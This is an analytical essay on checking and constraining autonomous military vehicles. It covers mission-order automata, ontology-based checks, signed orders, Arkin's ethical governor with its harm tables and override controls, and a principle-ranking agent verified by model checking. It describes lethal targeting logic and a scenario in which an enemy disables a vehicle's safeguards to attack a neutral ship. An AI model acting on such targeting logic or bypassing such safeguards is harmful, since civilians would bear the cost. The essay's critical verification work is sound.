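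Testing every path becomes harder as orders get longer. Suppose a mission has 20 goals in a row, each with three possible outcomes, and the vehicle goes on to the next goal whatever happens. There are 20 × 3 = 60 transitions, but 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of outcomes. A computer could generate all the sequences, but an officer who spent one minute on each would need more than 6,600 years to review them. Reviewing the transitions at the same rate would take an hour.

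For a mission of this size, people can test every transition but not every path. Because the automaton has no memory, the 60 transitions determine what it will do in every sequence, but a sequence of reasonable transitions may not make sense as a whole. In the example mission, it is reasonable to search Area B after failing in Area A, and to go to the rendezvous after searching Area B. Together, these steps bring the vehicle to the rendezvous without a sample, which would be pointless if it was meant to hand one over there. A tester who follows the whole path is more likely to notice this than one who checks each step separately.

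*Recursive Goal Refinement and Iterative Task Abstraction for Top-Level Control* (McGhee, Brutzman and Davis, 2012) puts the practical limit for testing every sequence at about five or six phases. The group has since gone beyond this with a simulated eight-phase mission to recover a sailor overboard, described in a 2020 report from the Naval Postgraduate School. Eight goals in a row with three outcomes each would give 6,561 sequences, though the real number depends on how the mission branches.

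The group keeps the order short by putting the detail at a lower level. "Search Area A" remains one goal in the order, even if the search itself has five phases. The officer has less to read, but the complexity is now in software that he cannot test in the same way.

### Making sure that the mission ends

The group sets three conditions to guarantee that a mission will end.

- The order must contain no loops. If failure in Area B sent the vehicle back to Area A, it might go back and forth until its battery ran out.
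- Every state must be reachable. If both outcomes of Goal 1 led to Goal 3, the vehicle would never take a sample in Area A. Strictly speaking, an unreachable goal does not stop a mission from ending, but it is a strong sign that the author made a mistake.
- The order must have no dead ends, meaning states that are not final but have no next step. A goal with a blank call has this effect, because the tactical level receives no command and so never sends a response.

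In an order that meets these conditions, the vehicle attempts each goal at most once and always has a next step, so it must reach a final state. Because such an order has no loops, people can also test every possible dialogue between the mission controller and the person playing the vehicle. McGhee (2014) explained in *A Short Essay on the Suitability of Implemented Turing Machines* that when there are loops, people can generally test only every transition and every output.

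However, work at sea is often repetitive, and one of the group's later missions, in which a vehicle tracks a lifeboat, contains a loop. The Naval Postgraduate School report lists conditions that can stop a repeated task, including a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, low power, damage, danger to friendly forces and an overriding command from a person. A limit of ten attempts makes the loop finite, because one could write it out as ten goals in a row.

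All this assumes that each goal ends, which depends on the tactical level. The depth-first search described earlier, in which the vehicle explores an uncharted area and closes off dead ends, shows why this can be difficult to ensure. The procedure divides the area into a grid, contains loops, and requires the vehicle to remember which cells it has closed.

The group tested every branch of this procedure, but no one can test it on every possible seabed. Even a grid of ten cells by ten, with each cell either open or blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, which is more than 10³⁰. Currents, faulty sensors and moving ships would add more cases.

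The group gives each goal a time limit in case the search gets stuck. If the search is still running when the limit expires, the tactical level reports failure, and the strategic level takes the branch that the order provides for failure. The officer does not need to know why the search got stuck, because he has already decided what the vehicle should do in that case.

The time limit for a search should be somewhat longer than the search normally takes. In the example, the vehicle covers a 500-by-3,000-metre area in ten parallel lines, a distance of about 30 kilometres, which takes roughly five and a half hours at 3 knots. A limit of five hours would make every normal search fail, and a limit of 24 hours could waste most of a day. Time limits also let the commander calculate the longest possible mission. The longest route in the example includes all five goals, so if their limits add up to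 60 hours, the mission must end within 60 hours.

In their 2017 position paper, Brutzman and colleagues allow the vehicle to report a time-out as a constraint outcome instead. A time-out in Area A then sends the vehicle to the rendezvous rather than to Area B.

A time limit catches software that takes too long, but not software that finishes on time with the wrong answer. If the vehicle mistakes a rock for the object it is looking for, it reports success and goes on to the next goal as ordered. The timer must also keep working when the search software freezes, so it is safer to run the timer separately.

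### What Phoenix and Aries did at sea

The group began building Phoenix in 1990, before it used this kind of automaton. Phoenix was about 1.8 metres long, and the group's accounts of its weight range from 230 to 270 kilograms. Thrusters across its body let it manoeuvre in tight spaces, so the group could test it in a swimming pool and a tank before taking it into Monterey Bay in the mid-1990s.

At the time, the group thought that replacing a submarine's commander required artificial intelligence, so Phoenix carried a separate computer that used Prolog to run the mission. The system started with a query, roughly whether the given rules, facts and goals allowed any way to carry out the mission. Prolog worked backwards from the query to find one, sending commands to the vehicle as it went. If it found none, the mission aborted.

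Prolog returns "no" when it cannot satisfy a query from its facts and rules. A missing fact could therefore have stopped a mission just as an impossible goal would. The missions also had no separate branches for failed phases, so nobody could test them by going through every outcome.

All of Phoenix's missions in the water succeeded, and the group never lost the vehicle. The group gave up rule-based reasoning because it had no general way to prove that a mission was correct, and because it came to think that such reasoning was unnecessary. McGhee recalled in 2014 that the group had at first considered Prolog's backward reasoning essential, but later concluded that flow charts could express all such missions. Another reason was that running two computers was cumbersome and connecting Prolog to the rest of the software was complicated.

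Aries, which replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, was about 2.4 metres long, weighed about 450 kilograms, and used a single computer. It could not be tested extensively in the tank because it had no thrusters across its body, so the group tested its mission software in a detailed simulation. Users defined each phase and chose which phase came next, which allowed the branching missions that Aries carried out at sea.

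According to the Naval Postgraduate School report, the researchers could prove that Aries's missions were programmed correctly because they could go through all possible outcomes. This is plausible for the sequence of goals, but it cannot include every way the vehicle might carry out a search, because the group itself argues that testing all of those is impossible. Neither Phoenix nor Aries had ethical constraints in its mission software. The group began to see the need for them in the early 2010s, when it considered experiments with larger and more powerful robots.

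### Does logic rule out reasoning at the top level?

The group also argues on theoretical grounds against using reasoning systems at the strategic level. It treats a set of rules and facts as the axioms of a formal system. It argues that, in general, nobody can prove such a system complete, and that if the axioms contain a hidden contradiction, the vehicle may behave unpredictably, so that no operator can answer for it. In support, the group claims that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that integer arithmetic cannot have any axiomatic basis.

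Gödel did not prove this, and arithmetic does have axioms. His first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic with addition and multiplication. For any such set, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Some weaker systems avoid this problem, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which has a complete set of axioms and in which a computer can decide whether any statement is true.

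Contradictory rules are a real danger, but Gödel's theorem does not show that people cannot find them. The rules for a search mission can be too simple for the theorem to apply. If they depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether Area A is empty or the camera works, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can quickly check every one for a contradiction.

Undecidability, a related idea, fits the group's argument better. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. But one can still prove that some programs will stop, and the group relies on such a proof when it trusts a depth-first search to finish in a finite area.

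The argument would also apply to the group's own design. In 2011, McGhee and colleagues described mission execution automata as more general than Turing machines, so no procedure can answer every question about all of them either. The group avoids this problem by banning loops and keeping orders short. Designers of reasoning systems can accept similar restrictions, and researchers have formally verified some software agents that choose a vehicle's actions by reasoning. The group also checks mission orders with a logic designed so that a computer can always reach an answer.

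The group has a stronger argument when it says that officers must be able to see what they are approving. If someone proved that a reasoning system would never enter a forbidden area, an officer would have good reason to trust that limit. But he still wouldn't have a list of what the vehicle might do inside the permitted area, which a five-goal order would give him. With a large neural network, he would usually have neither the list nor the proof, because the network contains no readable rules and can receive too many inputs for anyone to test them all. These are practical difficulties, not consequences of a theorem, and better methods may reduce them.

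A drawback of the short order is that it provides only for the outcomes its author thought of, and any other problem counts as a failure or a constraint outcome. If a fishing net blocks the direct route into Area B, a system that can reason might find another way in, while a vehicle with a fixed order and a simple search procedure may return without looking for one.

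## Checking that orders are coherent and that the vehicle can obey them

An officer who rehearses every path through an order learns which goal follows which, but not whether the vehicle has the equipment it needs. If he plays the part of the vehicle and types "y" after "Take a sample", he will not discover that the real vehicle has no sampler. The Naval Postgraduate School group therefore uses software to compare the order with a description of the vehicle before the main round of simulations and sea trials.

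### Form and meaning

Syntax is the form of an order. AVCL, the group's text format for orders, has a schema, a file that lists the entries an order may contain, where they go and what values they can take. Software that compares an order with the schema can catch a missing depth limit or a latitude of 95 degrees. The group's printed version of Goal 1 labels the latitude "latitude" but the longitude "y". If the schema expects "longitude", the order fails the check and someone has to correct it.

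The semantics of an order is its meaning. Suppose an officer assigns the five-goal search-and-sample mission to a vehicle with no sampling equipment. The order passes the syntax check because "take a sample" is a valid goal and every entry is in its place, but it is incoherent because the vehicle cannot do what Goal 2 requires. The 2020 Naval Postgraduate School report defines a semantically correct order as one that omits no prerequisites and contains no contradictions. Software can look for such faults only if it has facts about the mission and the vehicle, and rules that connect them.

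### The mission execution ontology

An ontology, in computing, is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate to each other. The group calls its own the mission execution ontology. Its main classes are these:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The whole order | Search and sample |
| Goal | One step of the order | Search Area A |
| Constraint | A condition that must hold during a goal or the whole mission | Able to detect surface contacts within 5,000 m |
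| Vehicle | A craft that might carry out the mission | Vehicle A |
| Vehicle feature | Something the craft has that helps it meet a goal's requirements or test a constraint | A sonar |
| End condition | The way a goal ends | Success, failure or constraint outcome |

People enter facts as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, in the Naval Postgraduate School's file for the mission to recover a sailor overboard, one statement makes Goal 1 the start of the mission, and another makes Goal 2 the next step if Goal 1 succeeds.

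The group wrote the ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is based on description logic, a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Description logics can express less than the logic that mathematicians normally use, but a program called a reasoner can always finish working out what follows from a set of statements written in them and whether any of the statements conflict. The group objects to letting a vehicle choose its goals by reasoning at sea, but it accepts reasoning here because a person can examine the result before launch.

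The published ontology has 28 rules. Five of them show how it works:

| Rule | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∃startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1.startsWith | A mission starts with exactly one thing, and that thing is a goal |
| M6 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(hasConstraint(M,C) ∘ canIdentify(V,C)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint on that mission |
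| M7 | performableBy(M,V) ⊑ ∀(includes(M,G) ∘ hasCapability(V,G)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it is capable of every goal in it |
| C3 | appliesTo ∘ includes ⊑ appliesTo | A constraint on a mission also applies to every goal in the mission |
| G7 | Goal(G) ⊑ ¬follows(G,G) | A goal cannot follow itself, directly or through other goals |

The symbol ⊑ means that whatever fits the left side must also fit the right side. The others mean "at least one" (∃), "and" (⊓), "every" (∀) and "not" (¬), while ∘ joins two relations into a chain. In C3, for example, Constraint 5 applies to the mission and the mission includes Goal 1, so Constraint 5 applies to Goal 1. M6 and M7 are not in standard description logic notation. M6 is easier to follow in this form:

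performableBy(M,V) ⇒ for every C: hasConstraint(M,C) ⇒ canIdentify(V,C)

"Identify" has a special meaning here. A vehicle can identify a constraint if it can recognise that it is about to break it.

### Assigning a vehicle whose sonar is too weak

Suppose Vehicle A's sonar detects ships only out to 3,000 metres, and an officer assigns it the search-and-sample mission. Constraint 5 requires the vehicle to be able to detect surface contacts within 5,000 metres. The check would go like this:

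1. The order states that the mission has Constraint 5.
2. The engineer who describes the vehicle records that Vehicle A cannot identify Constraint 5.
3. The officer enters Vehicle A as able to perform the mission.
4. From M6, the reasoner infers that Vehicle A can identify every constraint on the mission, including Constraint 5.
5. This contradicts the engineer's statement, so the reasoner reports an inconsistency, and the officer has to choose another vehicle or change the order.

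The published rules contain no distances, so the reasoner never compares 3,000 with 5,000. The engineer makes that comparison when he fills in the vehicle's description. If he relies on a brochure that gives the sonar's range in calm water, the order may pass even though the vehicle is unsuitable.

The engineer could also reasonably have entered that the vehicle can identify the constraint, in the ontology's sense, because a vehicle that monitors its own sonar can recognise that it does not meet the 5,000-metre limit. The vehicle would then satisfy M6 but breach the constraint from the moment of launch. Capability matching under M7 is a better safeguard. If the order's author enters detection at 5,000 metres as a requirement of Goal 1, a vehicle needs a feature that fulfils it, and Vehicle A has none.

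M6 also misses Constraints 3, 4 and 6, because it covers only constraints on the mission and these apply to particular goals. The group suggests adding a rule that a constraint on any goal also counts as a constraint on the mission. Programmers would have to keep this rule separate from C3. Otherwise Constraint 6, which keeps the vehicle 1,000 metres from any ship, would pass from Goal 1 up to the mission and then down to Goal 5, and no ship could come close enough to pick the vehicle up.

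### When information is missing

The check on Vehicle A worked only because the engineer had recorded what the vehicle could not do. The group therefore went too far in claiming that its rules make it impossible to define a valid mission that the intended vehicle cannot carry out.

OWL uses the open-world assumption, so it does not treat a statement as false merely because nobody has entered it. Suppose the engineer had left the entry for Constraint 5 blank. When the officer enters Vehicle A as able to perform the mission, the reasoner again infers that the vehicle can identify Constraint 5. Nothing contradicts that inference, so instead of rejecting the vehicle, the software adds a false statement about what it can do.

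The group reports a related difficulty with M6, M7 and the rule that defines capability. It is easy to state in OWL 2, the current version of the language, that a vehicle able to perform a mission can identify all the mission's constraints. It is much harder to get the reasoner to conclude from a vehicle's features that it can perform the mission. Even if Vehicle B can identify all six listed constraints, the reasoner cannot rule out a seventh that nobody has entered. Programmers can solve this by declaring the list complete, but they have to do so for each order. The group describes this part of the ontology as ongoing work.

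The group has a partial remedy for incomplete orders. Under the open-world assumption, an item declared to be a mission remains valid even if it has no goals. The group therefore prefers to enter the item's properties and have the reasoner infer from them whether it is a mission. An order without a starting goal would then not be classified as one. But the published sailor-overboard file declares its item to be a mission, so the reasoner would not detect a missing required part.

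M1 has a similar weakness, because OWL allows one thing to have two names. If an order gives both Goal 1 and Goal 5 as its start, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal instead of reporting an error, unless someone has stated that they are different.

The ontology alone cannot fully enforce the ban on loops. OWL can forbid a goal from leading straight back to itself, but suppose that failure in Area B sends the vehicle back to Area A. The reasoner can work out that Goal 1 now follows itself by way of Goal 3, but the form of OWL 2 that guarantees an answer does not allow a general rule against this, because "follows" carries over from one goal to the next. The group's solution is a separate program that checks each order for loops. It would be easy to write, but if nobody runs it, an order with a loop can pass the reasoner.

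### Queries and the published tests

SPARQL, a query language for statements of this kind, can fill some of these gaps. A query describes a pattern, and the software returns everything that matches it. To find the problem with Vehicle A's sonar, one could write:

```
SELECT ?c WHERE {
  :SearchAndSample :hasConstraint ?c .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { :VehicleA :canIdentify ?c }
}
```

This query lists every constraint on the mission that is not recorded as one Vehicle A can identify. Unlike the reasoner, it treats a missing entry as a problem, which is the safer assumption before a launch. It has to run on the facts that people entered, before the reasoner adds its conclusions, because the false inference about the sonar would otherwise hide the gap.

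The group uses SPARQL queries to test both the ontology and individual orders. According to the Naval Postgraduate School report, the queries are meant to determine whether an order satisfies its prerequisites and constraints, as well as tactical policies and rules of engagement. One published query is a much more modest test. It lists the branches from each goal in the sailor-overboard mission so that a person can compare them with the mission diagram.

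Blais and Brutzman (2020) report results from two kinds of check in *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*. They loaded an order for defending a merchant ship against pirates into Protégé, an ontology editor from Stanford University, and ran a reasoner called HermiT. The ontology contained 133 formal statements, and the order added 270. The reasoner exposed errors in the missions, which Blais and Brutzman then corrected. This is modest evidence that the method finds mistakes its designers have missed.

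Blais and Brutzman also queried the sailor-overboard mission for goals with an end condition. The query found none, and they marked this as something to review and fix, but the order may not have been at fault. In the group's design, the order gives the next goal for each possible ending, and the vehicle records the actual ending during the mission, so an order that no vehicle has yet carried out should contain no actual endings. Someone who knows the ontology has to work out whether an empty result means that the order is incomplete, that the query is wrong, or that all is well.

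An officer approves an order with a handful of goals, but the reasoner checks the 270 statements that a program generates from it. If the program drops a constraint, the reasoner may accept an order that differs from the officer's.

The Naval Postgraduate School report of August 2020 still called for demonstrations of the whole method on all its test missions. It also recommended further work to formalise vehicles, their features and their constraints, which capability matching depends on. An undated project summary from the school says the ontology's concepts have been demonstrated in tests and simulation, with field experiments still to come. The designers wrote both documents, and neither reports a trial in which outsiders planted faults in orders and counted how many the software found.

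Lane, Brown and colleagues also applied ontologies to robots in *An ontology-based approach to fault tolerant mission execution for autonomous platforms*, with the aim of keeping underwater vehicles operable. Their work supports the general idea of describing a vehicle and its mission in a formal vocabulary, but it does not test the Naval Postgraduate School's rules. It also addresses faults that arise during a mission, which a check before launch cannot rule out. A vehicle that was capable of every goal in harbour may lose a sensor on the second day.

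A common standard could make such descriptions easier to compare. The Naval Postgraduate School report lists P7007, a project by the engineering body IEEE to write an ontological standard for ethically driven robots and automation systems. In 2020 the Naval Postgraduate School group was working to align some of its terms and examples with the project. Shared definitions could let two navies mean the same thing by "constraint" or "capability", but each would still have to establish that its descriptions of its own vehicles were true.

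### Getting the approved order to the vehicle

These checks are wasted if the vehicle runs a different order from the one that passed. A faulty transfer might drop a line, or an enemy might change one. Under the group's requirement of consistent clarity, an order's meaning must not change between approval and execution. The group proposes digital signatures to help ensure this.

To sign an order, the commander's software first puts the text into a standard layout, so that a stray space does not make two identical orders look different. It then computes a short code, called a hash, from the text and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. The vehicle carries a matching public key, which it can use to check the signature but not to create one. If someone changes the maximum depth from 75 metres to 15, the signature no longer matches the order, and the vehicle should refuse the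 order.

Encryption stops an enemy from reading the order. Underwater links are slow, so the group would also compress the message. Software has to compress, sign and encrypt the message in the right sequence, or the steps interfere with one another. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School describe the combination as "partially demonstrated" but apparently completely feasible.

The standard that the group uses allows people to sign part of a document, and the signature protects only that part. If a commander signed the goals but not the constraints, an enemy could delete the 1,000-metre stand-off and the signature would still be valid. The signature also does not show that an order is recent. An enemy who recorded last week's order could send it again, so each order needs a serial number or an expiry date inside the signed text. The commander's secret key must also be protected, because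 anyone who steals it can sign in his name. The group treats key distribution as a separate matter.

Signatures also help to establish responsibility. In a scenario from the Naval Postgraduate School slides, an enemy captures a vehicle, disables its safeguards, sends it to attack a neutral ship, and then blames a rogue commander. Investigators would find no order for the attack signed by the commander, but they would also have to rule out that he had signed one and deleted the record. The group proposes a distributed ledger, a shared record with copies in many places, which would reveal any gap in the sequence of approved orders. The ledger was still future work in 2020. The signature would not protect the neutral ship, because the enemy has disabled the software that would have refused the order. It would protect the commander from a false accusation, and would prevent him from denying the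 order if he had signed it.

None of this removes the need to trust the vehicle's software. If a program translates the signed AVCL into the vehicle's own commands, the signature covers the AVCL but not the commands. The same slides refer to a lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, about programs that do something quite different from what their source code appears to do. He described a compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) that secretly added a master password to the login program. Reading the login program's source code would not have revealed this. A faulty or malicious translator could alter a mission in the same way after the officer had signed it.

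### Coherent orders can be unlawful

An order can pass every check described above even if carrying it out would be a war crime. Suppose a commander orders a vehicle to find and torpedo the lifeboats of a ship that has already sunk. The order has the correct syntax and a valid signature. It starts with one goal, contains no loops and has a next step for every outcome. The vehicle has a sonar that can find the boats and a torpedo that can destroy them, and it can identify every constraint on the mission.

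The group's descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. In their 2018 article, Brutzman and colleagues present the ontology as a way to confirm that orders contain "no logical or legal contradictions". Their 2017 position paper calls for orders that are "ethically validatable". But none of the 28 published rules mentions civilians, proportionality or surrender. A reasoner can find a conflict between an order and the law only if someone has written the relevant law as rules and entered the relevant facts, such as that the people in the boats are survivors.

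The rules do not clearly require an order to contain an ethical constraint. The plain-language version of rule M3 allows a mission to have no constraints, but the symbolic version uses ∃, which means there must be at least one. A constraint that the safety equipment must work would satisfy this stricter version without protecting the people in the lifeboats.

The rules also cannot detect a contradiction between the contents of two constraints. An order could require the vehicle to stay deeper than 20 metres and shallower than 15 metres, which is impossible. The published rules would miss this because they treat each constraint as a named item and do not check the depths. OWL 2 can handle numbers, so programmers could extend the ontology to catch the contradiction, but as published, a person or a simulation has to detect it. The rules therefore fall short of the Naval Postgraduate School project's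 stated goal of confirming that orders have no internal contradictions.

Software can still help with legal review by checking whether an order has the parts that lawyers require. For example, a query could list every attack goal that lacks a constraint requiring a person's permission. This would catch careless omissions, but it could not determine whether the person should give permission. The Naval Postgraduate School report leaves that judgement to people. It likens a commander's confirmation that an order correctly includes the rules of engagement to an audit. This fits the group's view that moral judgement belongs to humans, but it means that an order can pass every software check before anyone has considered whether it is lawful.

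## Enforcing constraints while the vehicle is operating

Checks before launch cannot deal with a situation nobody foresaw. For example, a vehicle with a lawful order to attack enemy patrol boats may find one with a hospital ship anchored beside it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that examines each attack just before the vehicle makes it. He called it an ethical governor, after the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

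### How the ethical governor works

The governor does not look for targets. It sits between the vehicle's ordinary control software and its weapons, and examines any lethal action that the control software proposes. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a procedure that would go like this for an uncrewed aircraft that has found an enemy convoy:

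1. The control software proposes to fire on the convoy.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the order allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks whether the aircraft has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the aircraft may not fire, but it can move to get a better view.
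4. It tests every prohibition drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, the aircraft may not fire.
5. It looks for an obligation to attack, drawn from the rules of engagement. At least one must apply.
6. It estimates the incidental harm, and searches for the weapon, firing pattern and release position that are most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the aircraft may not fire.
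7. If the attack passes every test, the aircraft fires. If a constraint blocks it, the governor informs the planning software and the operator which one.

The fifth step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that it does not require. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that this step helps to establish responsibility, because someone must write down in advance what the vehicle has to attack, and the operator must accept it. The drawback is that the vehicle has no discretion. A captain might let a convoy pass to avoid giving away his position, but a vehicle with the obligation "enemy convoys must be engaged" will attack whenever the other tests allow it.

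Each constraint has a plain-language description for people and a logical form for the software. The one that protects cultural sites looks like this:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both parts are true, the governor blocks the attack. As written, the prohibition does not apply to a target the aircraft has not identified, so in that case only the third step protects the site.

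In the sixth step the governor attempts the proportionality judgement that the Naval Postgraduate School group leaves to people. The prototype grades the target's importance from 1 to 5 and the expected civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. A table sets the maximum harm allowed at each grade: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. This is more flexible than a fixed 500-metre rule because the governor estimates the harm from each attack. But whoever filled in the table decided beforehand how much harm each grade of target justifies. Grade 5 allows every level of harm, so this test can never stop an attack on a top-priority target, however many people would die. Arkin's group described the table's values as hypothetical.

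### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its software for planning and simulating robot missions. One scenario was loosely based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft detected enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and its control software, which the researchers had set to attack every identified enemy, issued a command to fire. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, a reason that would not have applied if the funeral had been in an open field.

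In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the target's importance allowed some civilian harm. According to the prototype's invented weapon data, this bomb can hurt civilians 2,000 feet away but damages buildings only within 500 feet. A bomb could therefore land 600 feet from the hospital without breaking the rule against damaging it, and only the casualty estimate could account for patients outdoors.

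These tests show that the software applies its rules as intended when given correct facts. The simulation supplied those facts, including who the soldiers were and where the cemetery was. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a vehicle can identify its targets accurately. They acknowledged that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but expected machines to do it better than people eventually. The tests also did not compare the governor's choices with those of soldiers who had the same information.

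The group designed another component, the ethical adaptor, for cases in which the governor's estimate turns out to be wrong. After each attack, the adaptor compares the harm that the vehicle observes with the harm it predicted. If the difference is too large, the adaptor increases a number that the group calls guilt, while making clear that the robot feels nothing:

increase in guilt = a × (β − θ)

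Here β is a weighted total of casualties and damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. They stay disabled until people have reviewed what happened. In one simulation, a bomb unexpectedly killed two civilians. The adaptor can make a repeat less likely, but it acts only after people have died. The factor a is also smaller for more important missions, so the same two deaths would restrict the aircraft less.

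### Recording who authorised or overrode what

The responsibility advisor is a program for the people who send the vehicle out. According to Arkin and colleagues, an operator goes through five steps before a mission:

1. He enters his name, military number and latest training date, which the software verifies.
2. He chooses a mission that a superior has already approved.
3. He reads each obligation to attack in plain language and accepts it separately.
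4. He reads and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The record shows who authorised the mission and which rules he saw, but not whether he understood them. It relies on him to remember from his training the prohibitions that have not changed.

The design also lets people overrule the governor during the mission. One person can stop an attack. To permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must enter separate codes after reading an explanation of each prohibition they would override. The software then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped such a message "would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". Arkin and colleagues add that it may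 be wiser to leave out the power to permit blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

They combine the governor's decision with the override like this:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | Cannot fire |

The override reverses whatever the governor has decided, which is dangerous if the decision changes. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. A moment later a ferry comes close, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the table allows the weapon to fire. Separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack would prevent this, as would software that required the two codes again whenever the governor's decision changed.

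Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor, and they describe only the pre-mission steps as working. To test these, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and tried two missions. One was the cemetery scenario. The other came from a video in which a helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one still alive. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. This shows that it can retrieve the right text, but not that reading it will improve an officer's decision. The researchers were planning experiments to test whether it does.

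An override also needs a live link. If a vehicle were out of contact for four days, only the pre-mission steps would help, and any report to the lawyers would have to wait until the vehicle surfaced or returned.

### When every plan breaks a principle

A governor can always refuse an attack, because the vehicle can hold its fire. A moving vehicle may have no harmless option. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an uncrewed aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. Another aircraft, with people aboard, is crossing ahead. There are lights on both sides of the runway, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The software has three routes to choose from:

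| Route | What the aircraft might damage or hit, with its rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Itself (1), a person (3) |
| Continue ahead | A crewed aircraft (4) |

A higher rank means a more serious breach. The software compares the most serious breach in each plan and prefers the plan where that breach ranks lowest, so the aircraft turns left. If two plans tie, the software compares the next most serious breach. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field under power lines. Both plans risk damaging critical infrastructure, which ranks 4, so they tie. The field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which ranks 3, so the aircraft chooses the road.

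Dennis and colleagues wrote this software as a rational agent, a program that stores "beliefs" (information it treats as true), goals, and plans for reaching those goals. In normal conditions it uses plans people have written. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a 2018 paper on the same system, explains that the design assumes earlier testing or verification has ensured these plans are ethical. If none of them works, the agent gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might break, and the agent ranks the plans.

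The ranking ignores how likely or how extensive the harm is. Suppose the runway lights rule out a left turn, the crewed aircraft is almost clear of the runway, and the member of staff is directly in the path of a right turn. The agent would turn right and probably kill him to avoid a remote risk of hitting the aircraft, because any risk of rank 4 outweighs a near-certainty of rank 3. A pilot would almost certainly continue ahead.

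### What model checking proves about the agent

A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can reach in a given scenario and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues applied one to an agent in a scenario where an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent first turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft matches the turn. The agent then tries a left turn, which breaks the rules, and finally returns to base, which risks a collision but breaks fewer principles than an emergency landing.

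The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. One of them was:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

The symbol □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". φ₃ is the principle against hitting objects on the ground, and φ₄ is the more serious principle against hitting other aircraft. The formula means that if the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting something on the ground, it believes every untried plan risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. Together the four properties establish that the agent breaks a principle only when the remaining plans are at least as bad. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the same checker examines the code the agent will actually run. This avoids one of the translation steps that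 could introduce an error after an officer has approved an order.

The proof concerns the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the planner overlooked the person beside the runway, it would label the right turn a risk only to the aircraft. The agent would then turn right, and the proven property would still hold. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) therefore claims only that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario.

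The ranking can also contain a mistake. The printed program for the brake-failure scenario numbers the ranks in the opposite order from the text, with the crewed aircraft at 1 and the uncrewed aircraft's own safety at 4. Under the text's definition, this ranking would send the uncrewed aircraft straight at the crewed one. The researchers report that it turned left, so the working program must have interpreted the numbers differently. A model checker would catch such a mistake if someone stated the intended order separately, though no check can determine whether that order is morally right. The reported checks cover only the intruder scenario.

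Later researchers have combined model checking with categories like Arkin's. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and demonstrates it on an uncrewed aircraft.

### Who decides, and what a commander can inspect

Both designs move some decisions from the commander to software at sea. The table compares them with constraints in a mission order.

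| | Constraints in the order | Ethical governor | Ranking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The commander, before launch | The authors of the legal and mission rules; the operator accepts them before launch | The designers, who rank the principles |
| What the software decides at sea | Whether the vehicle is about to break a limit | Whether an attack may go ahead, and with which weapon | Which plan is the least bad |
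| What happens if no option meets the limits | The goal ends and the order gives the next step | The vehicle does not fire | The vehicle carries out the least bad plan |
| What the commander can inspect beforehand | Every sequence of goals, if the order is short | The rules and the table of acceptable harm | The ranking and the proved properties |

A commander can inspect more in the order than in the governor or the ranking agent. In the order from Brutzman and colleagues, he can see what follows each result, whereas he has to imagine the situations in which the governor's rules will apply. He can read the ranking agent's principles beforehand but not the plans, because the planner produces plans only when something has gone wrong.

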